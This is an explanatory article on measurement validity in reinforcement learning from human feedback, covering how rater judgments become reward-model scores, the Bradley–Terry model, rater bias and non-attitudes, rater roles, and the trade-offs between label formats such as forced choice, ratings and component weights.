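# Measurement validity in learning from human feedback

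## How human judgments become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as writing a condolence message or summarizing a contract. Most people who read two such messages or summaries can still say which they prefer. RLHF turns many of these judgments into a numerical score, called the reward, and then trains a model to produce outputs that score well. By January 2022, models trained with human feedback were the default in OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reported that they followed users' intentions much better than GPT-3, the company's earlier model.

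The human judgments in RLHF are measurements, and they can fail as other measurements do. A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) is a person who makes these judgments. A label is the recorded result of one judgment, such as "A preferred to B" or "70 out of 100". The reward model learns from labels to score any output, and the policy is the model that is trained further to get high scores.

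### From the rater's screen to the label

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes leaked OpenAI documents that give the most detailed recent picture of the work. Project Lily employs hundreds of contractors. A contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees a prompt that a real ChatGPT user typed, sometimes with the whole conversation. The dashboard leaves out the username but sometimes shows a summary of the user's past requests above the prompt. The contractor summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT responses.

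An instruction guide describes an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives accurate help, and reads as clear, natural and "appropriately warm". Raters also check for flattery and claims to human experience. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), ChatGPT is allowed to say that it found some information, but not to begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to".

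The summarizing step affects every rating after it. Suppose a user types "is this mole bad?" One rater takes this as a request for a list of warning signs, another as a request for reassurance and a push to see a doctor. They will rate the same responses by different standards, and a researcher who sees only the ratings can't tell why they differ.

Companies publish little about how they collect preference data. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls collection one of the most opaque parts of the method, because as of 2026 no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how its makers gathered them. The general procedure is well documented, though. A rater sees one prompt and two responses, preferably from the model in training or a close relative of it, and picks one. Some interfaces also have the rater indicate how strong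 the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, but reduced each answer to A or B for the reward model, so the training data didn't record the strength of the preference.

A "chosen" label means that a response was judged better than the other one on the screen, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice, so training has to infer which qualities mattered, and how much, from patterns across many similar pairs (*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, 2026). Some of those patterns have little to do with quality. For example, a rater may pick a long answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is false (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

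### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a response. Training connects the scores to the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 0.4 gives 60%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) also writes the formula as e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))), so each response's chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength.

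For each label, training adjusts the model to raise the probability that its scores give to the rater's choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the penalty as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.91 if the model scores the chosen response 0.4 below the rejected one, and 0.51 if it scores it 0.4 above. With enough labels on one pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose one response over the other. If raters split 60 to 40, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

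A score gap reflects how consistently raters chose one response over the other, not how much the difference matters. A small improvement in layout that nearly everyone notices will produce a larger gap than a dangerous error that half the raters miss.

The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal result, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and differ in score by 0.4, a λ of 0.2 makes the higher-scoring one e² times as likely as the other, or about 7.4 times. A weak penalty therefore turns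 modest differences in score into large differences in probability between responses that no rater has read.

### What comparisons leave open

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a medical question scores of 2.0 and 1.6, and two poems written for another prompt scores of 5.0 and 4.6. It predicts a 60–40 split for each pair. Adding 3 to both medical scores would not change the prediction, so comparing the medical answers with each other, or the poems with each other, cannot show whether the original or the raised scores are right. The poem that scored 5.0 is therefore not necessarily a better response than the medical answer that scored 2.0.

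Within a single set of items, the remedy is a convention: *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* makes the scores sum to zero. But when raters compare responses only within prompts, each prompt needs its own convention, and the comparisons provide no way to align these conventions. A real reward model still outputs some general score level for each prompt, which comes from the model's design, its starting weights and how training on one prompt affects others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

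Adding a constant to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the ideal policy, because it multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The constant matters when someone uses a score by itself. A filter that releases any response scoring above 3 would pass both poems and block both medical answers, although nothing in the raters' judgments supports treating them differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* advises an extra calibration step before anyone uses scores to route queries or block unsafe outputs.

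The theory also allows raters to compare responses to different prompts, which would link the reward levels of those prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends this practice, on the ground that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so raters mislabel fewer pairs. But raters would have to answer odder questions, such as whether a poem is better as a poem than another response is as medical advice, and two raters might not understand such a question in the same way.

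### The vocabulary of measurement

The construct is the quality a label should capture. Project Lily's guide names a broad one, the excellent response, whose parts include intent, accuracy and style.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. If a rater judges the same 100 pairs on Monday and Friday and makes the same choice on 95 of them, the labels are highly reliable.

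Validity is the degree to which the labels measure the intended construct and support the use people make of them. A rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly reliable but has hardly any validity as a judge of helpfulness. Validity depends as much on the use as on the construct. According to Tech Times UK, Project Lily does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. Its labels could therefore be good evidence about tone but poor evidence about truth.

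Random error is variation without a consistent direction. A tired rater who clicks the wrong button sometimes favors the worse response and sometimes the better one, and these slips tend to cancel out over many independent labels. Bias is error with a consistent direction, such as a habit of mistaking length for thoroughness, so collecting more labels of the same kind repeats the error.

Measurement invariance means that a question works the same way across groups of raters or across time. British universities give their highest class of degree for marks of about 70, while at many American colleges a 70 is a C. Raters from the two systems might agree about a response and still give it different scores. Invariance can also fail over time. One Project Lily reviewer complained, in Tech Times UK's summary, that the rules constantly shift and often contradict each other, so raters may be answering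 different questions before and after a change.

### Why bias matters more than noise

If response A is 0.4 worse than response B to the same prompt, careful raters should prefer A in σ(−0.4), or 40%, of comparisons.

If 20% of the labels flip at random, A keeps four-fifths of the comparisons it would have won and gains one-fifth of those it would have lost, so its win rate becomes 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. B still ranks first, and would at any flip rate below one half.

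Suppose instead that A is longer and raters unknowingly give it a bonus of 0.6 for its length. The gap is now −0.4 + 0.6 = +0.2, and raters choose A 55% of the time. Experimenters can test for this preference by varying length while holding content fixed. The table shows the resulting policy in each case, assuming the two responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength λ is 0.2.

| Labels | A wins | Learned gap, r(A) − r(B) | Ideal policy after training |
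|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 40% | −0.40 | B is 7.4 times as likely as A |
| 20% flipped at random | 44% | −0.24 | B is 3.3 times as likely as A |
| Length bonus of 0.6 for A | 55% | +0.20 | A is 2.7 times as likely as B |

Random flips shrink the gap between A and B by pulling every result toward 50%, and extra labels do not restore it. With random flips alone, though, extra labels do make the order more reliable. With 100 noisy labels, A still has about a one-in-ten chance of coming out ahead by luck, and with 1,000 the chance is below one in ten thousand. Under the length bonus, extra labels make the wrong order more certain. B comes out ahead by luck about one time in seven at 100 labels, and less than one time in a thousand at 1,000.

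The figure of 1,000 assumes independent labels, but raters who share an employer and working conditions may make correlated errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with one label each and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative, since nobody has measured it among RLHF raters.

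A bias can change the reward even if it affects only some raters. The same paper proposes the untested hypothesis that raters under prolonged strain come to favor emotionally validating responses. If a fifth of the labels come from raters under such strain, and the strain raises their preference for a validating response by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. The score gap moves by only 0.12, but at a λ of 0.2 that makes the favored response 1.8 times as likely as the other.

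Raters who deliberately do bad work may do less damage than an honest preference that many raters share. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes someone who has rated outputs for several AI companies and either chooses at random or purposely picks the worst response. This person doubts that it makes much difference among hundreds of other raters. In the example above, if one rater in ten chose at random, A's share would rise from 40% to 41%. If that tenth picked the response they thought worse, it would rise to 42%. More than half the raters would have to deliberately pick the response they thought worse to reverse the ranking, whereas a length bonus above 0.4 shared by all raters would also reverse it.

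Checking the labels for internal consistency will not reveal the bonus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, log odds must add up, so if A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.3, A must lead C by 0.7. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) turns this into an exact test. A single set of scores can reproduce the labels' log odds only if those log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as from A to B to C and back to A. A consistent preference for a familiar format or a concise answer passes this test because it adds a fixed amount to each response's score, and these amounts cancel around the loop. Raters indifferent to length would also produce exactly A's 55% if A really were better by 0.2, so no number of A-or-B labels on that pair can distinguish the two situations.

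## Deciding what a rating is meant to measure

Researchers have to define the construct, meaning what a rating is supposed to measure, before they can call raters' preference for long answers an error. That preference is a bias if ratings should capture accuracy, but it belongs in the data if they should capture how much people enjoy reading an answer.

Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four levels of measurement. The background concept is the loose everyday idea, such as helpfulness. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, for example "the user can finish the task without consulting another source". The instrument is the question, screen and instructions that raters see, and the measurements are their labels. They argue that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the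 background concept to the instrument.

Without a definition, each rater has to supply their own. A rater who sees only the word "helpful" may reasonably give a high rating to a charming recipe with the wrong oven temperature. The definition above would let the rater tell that the recipe has failed.

### When a label measures a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give three conditions under which it is reasonable to treat labels as preferences. The construct must be well defined, so that raters share an understanding of what they are judging. Raters must already hold attitudes that are stable across time and context. And the elicitation must be valid, meaning the interface captures the construct without systematic distortion.

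Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, one response says 100°C and the other 90°C, and raters have to pick the correct one. All three conditions hold, and a few wrong clicks will average out. Now suppose the user asks "Should I forgive my brother?" and raters have to pick the better response. Some will take "better" to mean kinder and others more practical. Many will never have thought about what a good answer would be, and may pick a response because it has a tidy numbered list. More labels would give a more precise figure, but it would be hard to say what the figure measured.

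Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one response is clearly better. They worry most about judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice.

### People who answer without an opinion

The doubt that people hold stable attitudes comes from political science. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions three times, at two-year intervals. Their answers generally matched about as well over four years as over two, whereas they should have matched less well over four if people had been gradually changing their minds.

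Converse found only one plausible explanation for this pattern, which was that some people had a firm opinion and never changed it, while the rest answered as if flipping a coin. He tested this "black and white" model on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power, and it fitted almost perfectly. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that issue. The model fitted other issues a little less well, probably because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

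Consistent answers don't prove that a person has an opinion. Suppose people are asked the same question three times, and 20% hold a firm view while the other 80% flip a coin between two answers each time. A quarter of the coin-flippers, or 20% of the sample, will give the same answer all three times by luck. Half of the people who look consistent would then have no opinion.

To check whether the answers were unstable because the questions were badly written, Converse picked out people who had raised an issue on their own elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much more stable, approaching the stability of party loyalty. Since the questions worked for people who had something to report, Converse concluded that reliability depends on the respondent as well as the question. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, he named the unstable answers "non-attitudes"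 in a 1970 essay.

Raters are under more pressure to answer than voters are, because answering is their job. Anthropic's eight-point scale had no neutral midpoint, so a rater with no preference still had to favor one response.

### Preferences that form during the question

Other people do react to the options but have no settled ranking until someone asks for one. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews the evidence that people often build preferences while answering. The evidence concerns procedure invariance, the principle that the way of asking should not change the order of preference. Weight satisfies this principle, since a brick that is heavier than a book on a pan balance is also heavier on a sliding scale.

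Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that preferences between gambles can violate it. They offered 173 male students pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1;
- a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) contradicted themselves every time they had chosen the safer bet, by pricing the riskier one higher. The opposite contradiction was rare, and 83% of the students never made it.

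Lichtenstein and Slovic think the pattern arises because people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward, usually too little. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so they give the odds more weight. Students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them, so indifference doesn't explain the reversals.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also recorded an interview with one student who had reversed his preference between two bets when asked to price them. He chose the safer bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he asked 500, 650 and 550 points for the riskier bet. A check of only his choices, or only which bet he priced higher, would have found him perfectly reliable, even though the two methods gave opposite rankings.

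Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. Slovic describes two who set out to discredit the effect and designed their experiments to address thirteen possible flaws in the earlier work, but still found it. Reversals disappeared only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters repeat their task many times, but they don't usually lose money if they prefer A and then give B the higher score.

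In a later experiment that Slovic reviews, only 10% of reversals involved circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The other 90% came from the change of method. The loop test for Bradley–Terry scores checks for contradictions among comparisons, so it would miss most such reversals.

Preferences formed this way may also be short-lived. Simon and co-authors (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, and that these shifts had faded a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A label records the preference at the moment of decision, but training uses the label for months afterward.

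### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to sort raters' responses into four kinds, each of which calls for different handling.

A non-attitude is a response from a rater who has no preference but has to enter an answer. In one study, a rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers would exclude such responses or give them less weight.

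A constructed preference arises when the material raises real considerations and the rating depends on which ones come to mind. One rater gave an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points once and 54 another time, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such ratings carry some information, and the remedy is to ask a better question and interpret the result cautiously. For example, a team could ask separately whether the answer was fair and whether it was direct.

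A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the procedure, such as when a rater thinks 1 is the top score or doesn't read the response. The team should fix the task or screen the raters.

A genuine preference is stable over time and across rewordings of the question, predicts what the person does, and fits with their related views. Such preferences belong in the training data. If people with genuine preferences disagree, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend methods that represent the disagreement instead of treating it as noise.

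The line between a non-attitude and a constructed preference is blurry, and it depends on whether the researcher judges that the material gives raters any plausible basis for a preference. A reply to "Hello" gives them almost no basis for judging harm, but it may be a good test of warmth, which Project Lily's raters judge. The same erratic scores could therefore be non-attitudes in one project and constructed preferences in another.

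### What the rater is there to do

Even a genuine preference can be the wrong thing to collect. For example, a rater may enjoy sarcasm when the company wants a polite assistant. Whether the rater's label is a mistake depends on why the company asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The designers can overrule any label they disagree with. OpenAI's researchers described their early instruction-following models this way, writing that they were aligning the models to their own preferences. When they hired raters, they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff.

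In the evidence role, raters know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as a safe dose of a drug, or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this category because the company let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

In the authority role, raters settle the question like a small legislature, and the designers accept the result even if they would have decided differently. Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has that authority, but a random or representative group might if the designers agree to let it decide.

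Coyne uses the 2020 US presidential election as an example of political controversy. Suppose a user asks who won. Response A says Joe Biden won, and response B says the subject is divisive and declines to answer. Of 100 raters, 60 choose A and 40 choose B. The Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.4 higher than B whatever the raters' role, but the role determines what the 40 labels for B mean and how to check them.

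| Role | Question for raters | What the 40 labels for B are | Test of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response fits company policy? | Errors, if the policy is to state certified results | Agreement with labels from the people who wrote the policy |
| Evidence about facts | Which response correctly says who won? | Errors | Agreement with the public record on this and similar questions |
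| Evidence about public preferences | Which response would you want to get? | An estimate that 40% of the public would want B | Agreement with a separate, representative survey |
| Authority | Should the system answer or decline? | Valid votes for the losing side | A representative group, a question its members understood, and designers who accept the result |

If a good survey found that 75% of the public wanted A, that would count against the labels as evidence of public preferences, but it wouldn't show whether raters had applied the company's policy correctly. The meaning of high agreement among raters, a common check on quality, also depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. Coyne argues that this check suits extension, where raters apply the company's policy, and evidence about facts. In both cases raters should converge on one answer, though they can all share a mistake. A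 divided public should produce divided labels, so a team that removes dissenters from a sample of the public makes the sample less representative.

When a vote has the authority to decide the answer, it isn't an estimate of a separate right answer, so a team can't score the outcome against an answer key. The team can still check that voters understood the question and that the labels recorded what they decided.

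Coyne recommends authority for this prompt. Who won is a matter of fact, but the public should have a say in whether a widely used system declines to answer, because that decision affects them. One could object that declining to state a certified result is a failure of accuracy, which a vote can't excuse. Having raters judge an answer's accuracy separately from the decision to answer would resolve part of this dispute. Coyne generally advises splitting ratings this way and choosing a role for each part. For style, Coyne leans toward extension, since companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. Project Lily's standards for warmth fit that role.

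Many projects don't state what role raters should take. OpenAI's early instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying by whose standard. One rater might follow what they took to be company policy while another followed their own conscience, and the reward model would average the two. Coyne suspects that this explains some of the low agreement among raters. A company can also choose raters because they agree with its staff and then present the results as the public's verdict, which makes the public appear to share responsibility for decisions the company controlled.

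### Evidence that the labels capture the construct

Once a team has decided which construct to measure and what role the raters play, it can look for evidence that the labels measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) treat validity as a matter of degree and describe seven kinds of evidence for it. Four of these apply especially easily to feedback data.

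Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Since Project Lily's ratings largely leave out accuracy, they would have poor content validity as a measure of overall helpfulness. A team can check content validity before collecting any labels by comparing its definition of the construct with the rater instructions. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't have the instructions. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that labs normally keep them private, and that OpenAI published a set in 2022 but later took it down.

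Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people compare pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This convergence is weak, but both sets of labels could still be informative, because two labels would agree about 56% of the time if each independently had a 67% chance of picking the better response. The figure doesn't show which set is less accurate. Jacobs and Wallach warn that even strong agreement can be falsely reassuring if nobody has validated the other measure.

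A measure has discriminant validity when its scores correlate with measures of other constructs only as much as the constructs themselves are related. Some correlation between reward and length is reasonable, since a fuller answer is sometimes better. In Wu's experiments, the correlation was 0.16 when a reward model learned from the original labels. When Wu randomly swapped half the labels, which left no information about quality, the reward model still ranked responses partly by length, with a correlation of 0.39. (The two figures use different correlation statistics, so the size of the increase is approximate.)

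A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something relevant that wasn't part of the question or the scoring. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of US health care programs that used patients' predicted costs to measure their medical needs. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because unequal access to care had affected what they spent. For feedback data, a team could ask raters which of two pieces of code better solves a problem, then run both. If the preferred code fails as often as the rejected code, the labels are poor evidence of correctness, even if they accurately reflect what readers like.

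Predicting more labels of the same kind doesn't count as predictive validity. A reward model may correctly predict 90% of the choices in a held-out set because it has learned that the raters prefer longer responses.

### Three objections

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four kinds of response need different treatment. One objection is that researchers may not need a new taxonomy, because they can extend the Bradley–Terry model with separate parameters for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that putting all four kinds on one scale of noisiness hides the difference between an answer with no information and one that is informative only under a particular wording.

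The objection is partly right. Converse's black-and-white model was itself a noise model, and it estimated how many people had no opinion. But he could fit it only because interviewers asked the same people the same questions three times, and an ordinary preference dataset doesn't repeat questions this way. A statistical model can also estimate that raters favor long responses by 0.6, but it can't show whether that effect is an error, so someone still has to decide whether to subtract it.

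The second objection is that unstable choices are still usable. In a random-utility model, of which Bradley–Terry is one, each option has an average appeal plus a part that varies from one occasion to the next. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and a reward model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to read a constructed preference. The trouble is that very different behavior can produce the same 75%:

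- Every rater leans toward A and picks it three times in four.
- Half the raters always pick A, and the other half have no view and guess.
- Every rater picks whatever is on the left, and A was on the left three times in four.

Each case gives A a lead of about 1.1, so the labels alone aren't enough to distinguish them. Asking the same raters again would separate the first two, since a rater's two answers would match 62.5% of the time if every rater leans toward A and 75% of the time if half the raters guess. In the third case, showing A on the left exactly half the time would produce an even split.

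The betting experiment also shows that unstable preferences can reverse mostly in one direction. In the first experiment, students contradicted about 83% of their choices of the safer bet and only about 6% of their choices of the riskier one. These reversals made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all responses, respectively. The two shares would have been about equal if students had a single ranking and made errors equally often in both tasks.

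The third objection is that RLHF raters have an easier task than Converse's voters. They compare two texts in front of them, while the voters had to produce views on foreign aid. Lambert makes the related point that people can often tell which answer is better long before they could write a good one. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparisons are sometimes more direct and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

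Wu tested how firmly people hold to such choices. After choosing between two AI responses, participants explained their choice on a new page. In 200 cases, that page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these cases. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other response, which contained factual errors, as "specific and accurate".

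This suggests that many people don't form a firm preference they can later recognize, even when they have two concrete texts to compare, and that a rater's written explanation is weak evidence that the label was sound. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one response, so participants had to rely on memory, and some gave reasons that fit the response they had actually chosen.

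Even when two answers are easy to compare, a rater may not know what to compare them on. Both answers to the election question are one sentence long and take a few seconds to read. But a rater who sees only "Which is better?" has to guess whether the company wants them to apply its policy, check the facts or vote for the answer they prefer.

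## Choosing how raters record their answers

A rater who knows what to judge still has to fit the judgment into the answer format provided. Suppose a user asks "is this mole bad?" Response A is one curt line telling the user to see a doctor. Response B is a friendly, well-organized list of warning signs that never mentions a doctor. The rater thinks A is slightly better. The table shows labels this opinion might produce in five common formats, plus a sixth format that collects labels from users.

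| Format | Possible label | Missing from the label | What training assumes | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | How much better A is, and whether the rater guessed | The share of raters choosing A reflects the gap in quality | Repeated labels on the same pair split about evenly |
| Graded comparison | A is slightly better | Whether either response is good | "Slightly" means the same to every rater | Some raters use only the extreme options |
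| Numerical rating | A: 5 out of 7; B: 5 out of 7 | Small differences | Steps are equal, and raters share one scale | Most scores bunch at one or two values |
| Component ratings | A: safety 4, clarity 2; B: safety 2, clarity 4 | Qualities that nobody listed | Raters judge each component separately, and the weights are right | All components rise and fall together |
| Rubric checklist | A passes 2 of 4 items; B passes 3 | Qualities outside the list | The items cover the task | Experts reject responses that pass every item |
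| Thumbs up or down | One user clicks thumbs up on B | The alternative response, and the views of users who didn't click | Users who click resemble those who don't | Clicks disagree with a random survey |

### Ties, missing opinions and strength of preference

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for a tie, so a team that lets raters answer "equal" has to decide how to handle those answers. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 see no difference. If the team drops the ties, the split is 60 to 40 and the score gap is 0.4. If it counts each tie as half a vote for each response, the split is 55 to 45 and the gap is 0.2. At the penalty strength used in the earlier examples (λ = 0.2), the ideal policy makes A more than seven times as likely as B if the team drops the ties, but less than three times as likely if it counts them as half votes.

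Forced choice hides this problem. If the 50 indifferent raters choose at random, the result is again about 55 to 45. If they all pick the tidier response, and that is A, A wins 80 to 20 and the gap grows to 1.4.

Some teams accept this risk because a tie button lets raters avoid close comparisons. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) left out the tie option to make raters look harder at small differences. Raters chose between "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, or said that neither response was valid. The team averaged the three most similar labels for each pair. The average rounded to zero for 22% of pairs because the raters had disagreed, in some cases over responses they would otherwise have called tied. The team excluded these pairs from training.

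A tie is also different from having no opinion. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) gave people separate buttons for "same" and "can't tell". They kept the "same" answers, which are evidence that two scores should be close, and discarded the "can't tell" answers, which are no evidence about the scores.

Raters use a "not applicable" option when they have one. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people from 35 countries talked with AI models and rated the responses. Participants also rated particular qualities of the response they liked best, and could answer "not applicable". In conversations on topics they chose, they picked that option for 21% of the questions about values and 19% of those about diversity. Without it, many would presumably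 have entered a number anyway.

Graded comparisons record the strength of a preference, but the usual training formula ignores it. Wang and colleagues tested two formulas that use it, where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

- Margin: penalty = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)
- Scaled: penalty = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The margin version uses m as a minimum gap, so it trains the reward model to score the chosen response in a "much better" pair at least three points above the rejected one. The scaled version uses m as a weight, so a "much better" label counts as much as three "slightly better" labels. On RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 response pairs with known preferences, the reward models trained with the ordinary formula and the margin version both scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the scaled version scored 92.7%.

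The choice of formula can matter more when raters disagree. Suppose 60 raters find A slightly better because of its layout, and 40 find B much better because A contains a dangerous error. The ordinary formula puts A ahead by 0.4. If a team applied the scaled formula to each rater's label, B would have 120 votes to A's 60 and lead by 0.7. That seems right in this case, but the scaled formula also triples the influence of a rater who calls every difference "much better". Strong preferences tend to be more stable than slight ones, which is another reason to record preference strength.

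### When ratings and comparisons conflict

A reward model trained on numerical ratings usually minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the rating, so its best prediction for a response is the average of that response's ratings. If five raters give a response 1 out of 7 and five give it 7, the model learns a score of 4, just as it would if all ten gave it a 4.

Ratings have the advantage that they can record how good a response is, not just whether it is better than another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, an earlier Nvidia dataset, that ratings can be compared across prompts, unlike Bradley–Terry scores. This works only if raters mean the same thing by a 4 when they judge a poem and when they judge medical advice.

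Ratings and pairwise comparisons should at least agree about which of two responses is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw them in pairs and chose the first, the second or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined the verdicts of three. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response in each pair as the preferred one.

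Ratings and comparisons conflicted for 59.4% of the pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the formats produced opposite winners. They agreed on the other 40.6%, compared with about 33% expected by chance given the same proportions of ties and wins.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of the format, because different people used each one. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth worker's comparisons matched the combined verdict of the other three, giving half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%, compared with 63.1% between the ratings and comparisons under the same scoring. Much of the conflict could therefore be ordinary disagreement between people. But one worker's answers are noisier than the combined verdict of three, so two groups using the same format would probably have agreed more often than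 this, and the format may account for the difference.

The workers' explanations suggest that the choice between comparing responses and rating them separately mattered in some cases. For one pair, workers who compared the responses liked the second for including more and found the first dull. Those who rated them separately marked the second down for being dense and not following the instructions.

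The evaluation format also affected which training method appeared to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results side by side, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the results separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison model and 5 for the ratings model. A team that tests a policy only in the format it used for training may overestimate its progress.

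In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters scored each of two responses on a five-point scale and then compared them. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Some of this agreement is artificial, since raters had just entered the scores and the team had removed outlying labels. Even so, raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, because the five-point scale was too coarse to register these preferences.

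Wang and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and comparisons of the same responses. On RewardBench, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. Training on ratings first and comparisons second raised the score to 93.7%. These small differences suggest that a team can often choose the format that suits its purpose, such as ratings if it needs a minimum standard or comparisons if it needs to separate two good answers.

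### Components and their weights

An overall score of 5 doesn't show whether a response was correct but unclear or clear but wrong. A team can ask about these components separately and combine them into a reward, usually with a weighted sum. HelpSteer2's raters scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. For some of its training, the team combined the reward model's predictions as follows:

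reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose response A, the curt one about the mole, scores 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and 3 for coherence, while B scores 4, 2 and 4. A's reward is 6.5 and B's is 6.0. If the weight on correctness were below 0.55, B would have the higher reward with the same scores.

Wang and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated the preferred responses from the rejected ones in RewardBench, so the weights reflect the preferences of the people who built that test. Helpfulness and correctness are also so closely related in this dataset that swapping their weights would change few rankings. The exact weights are therefore weak evidence of which matters more.

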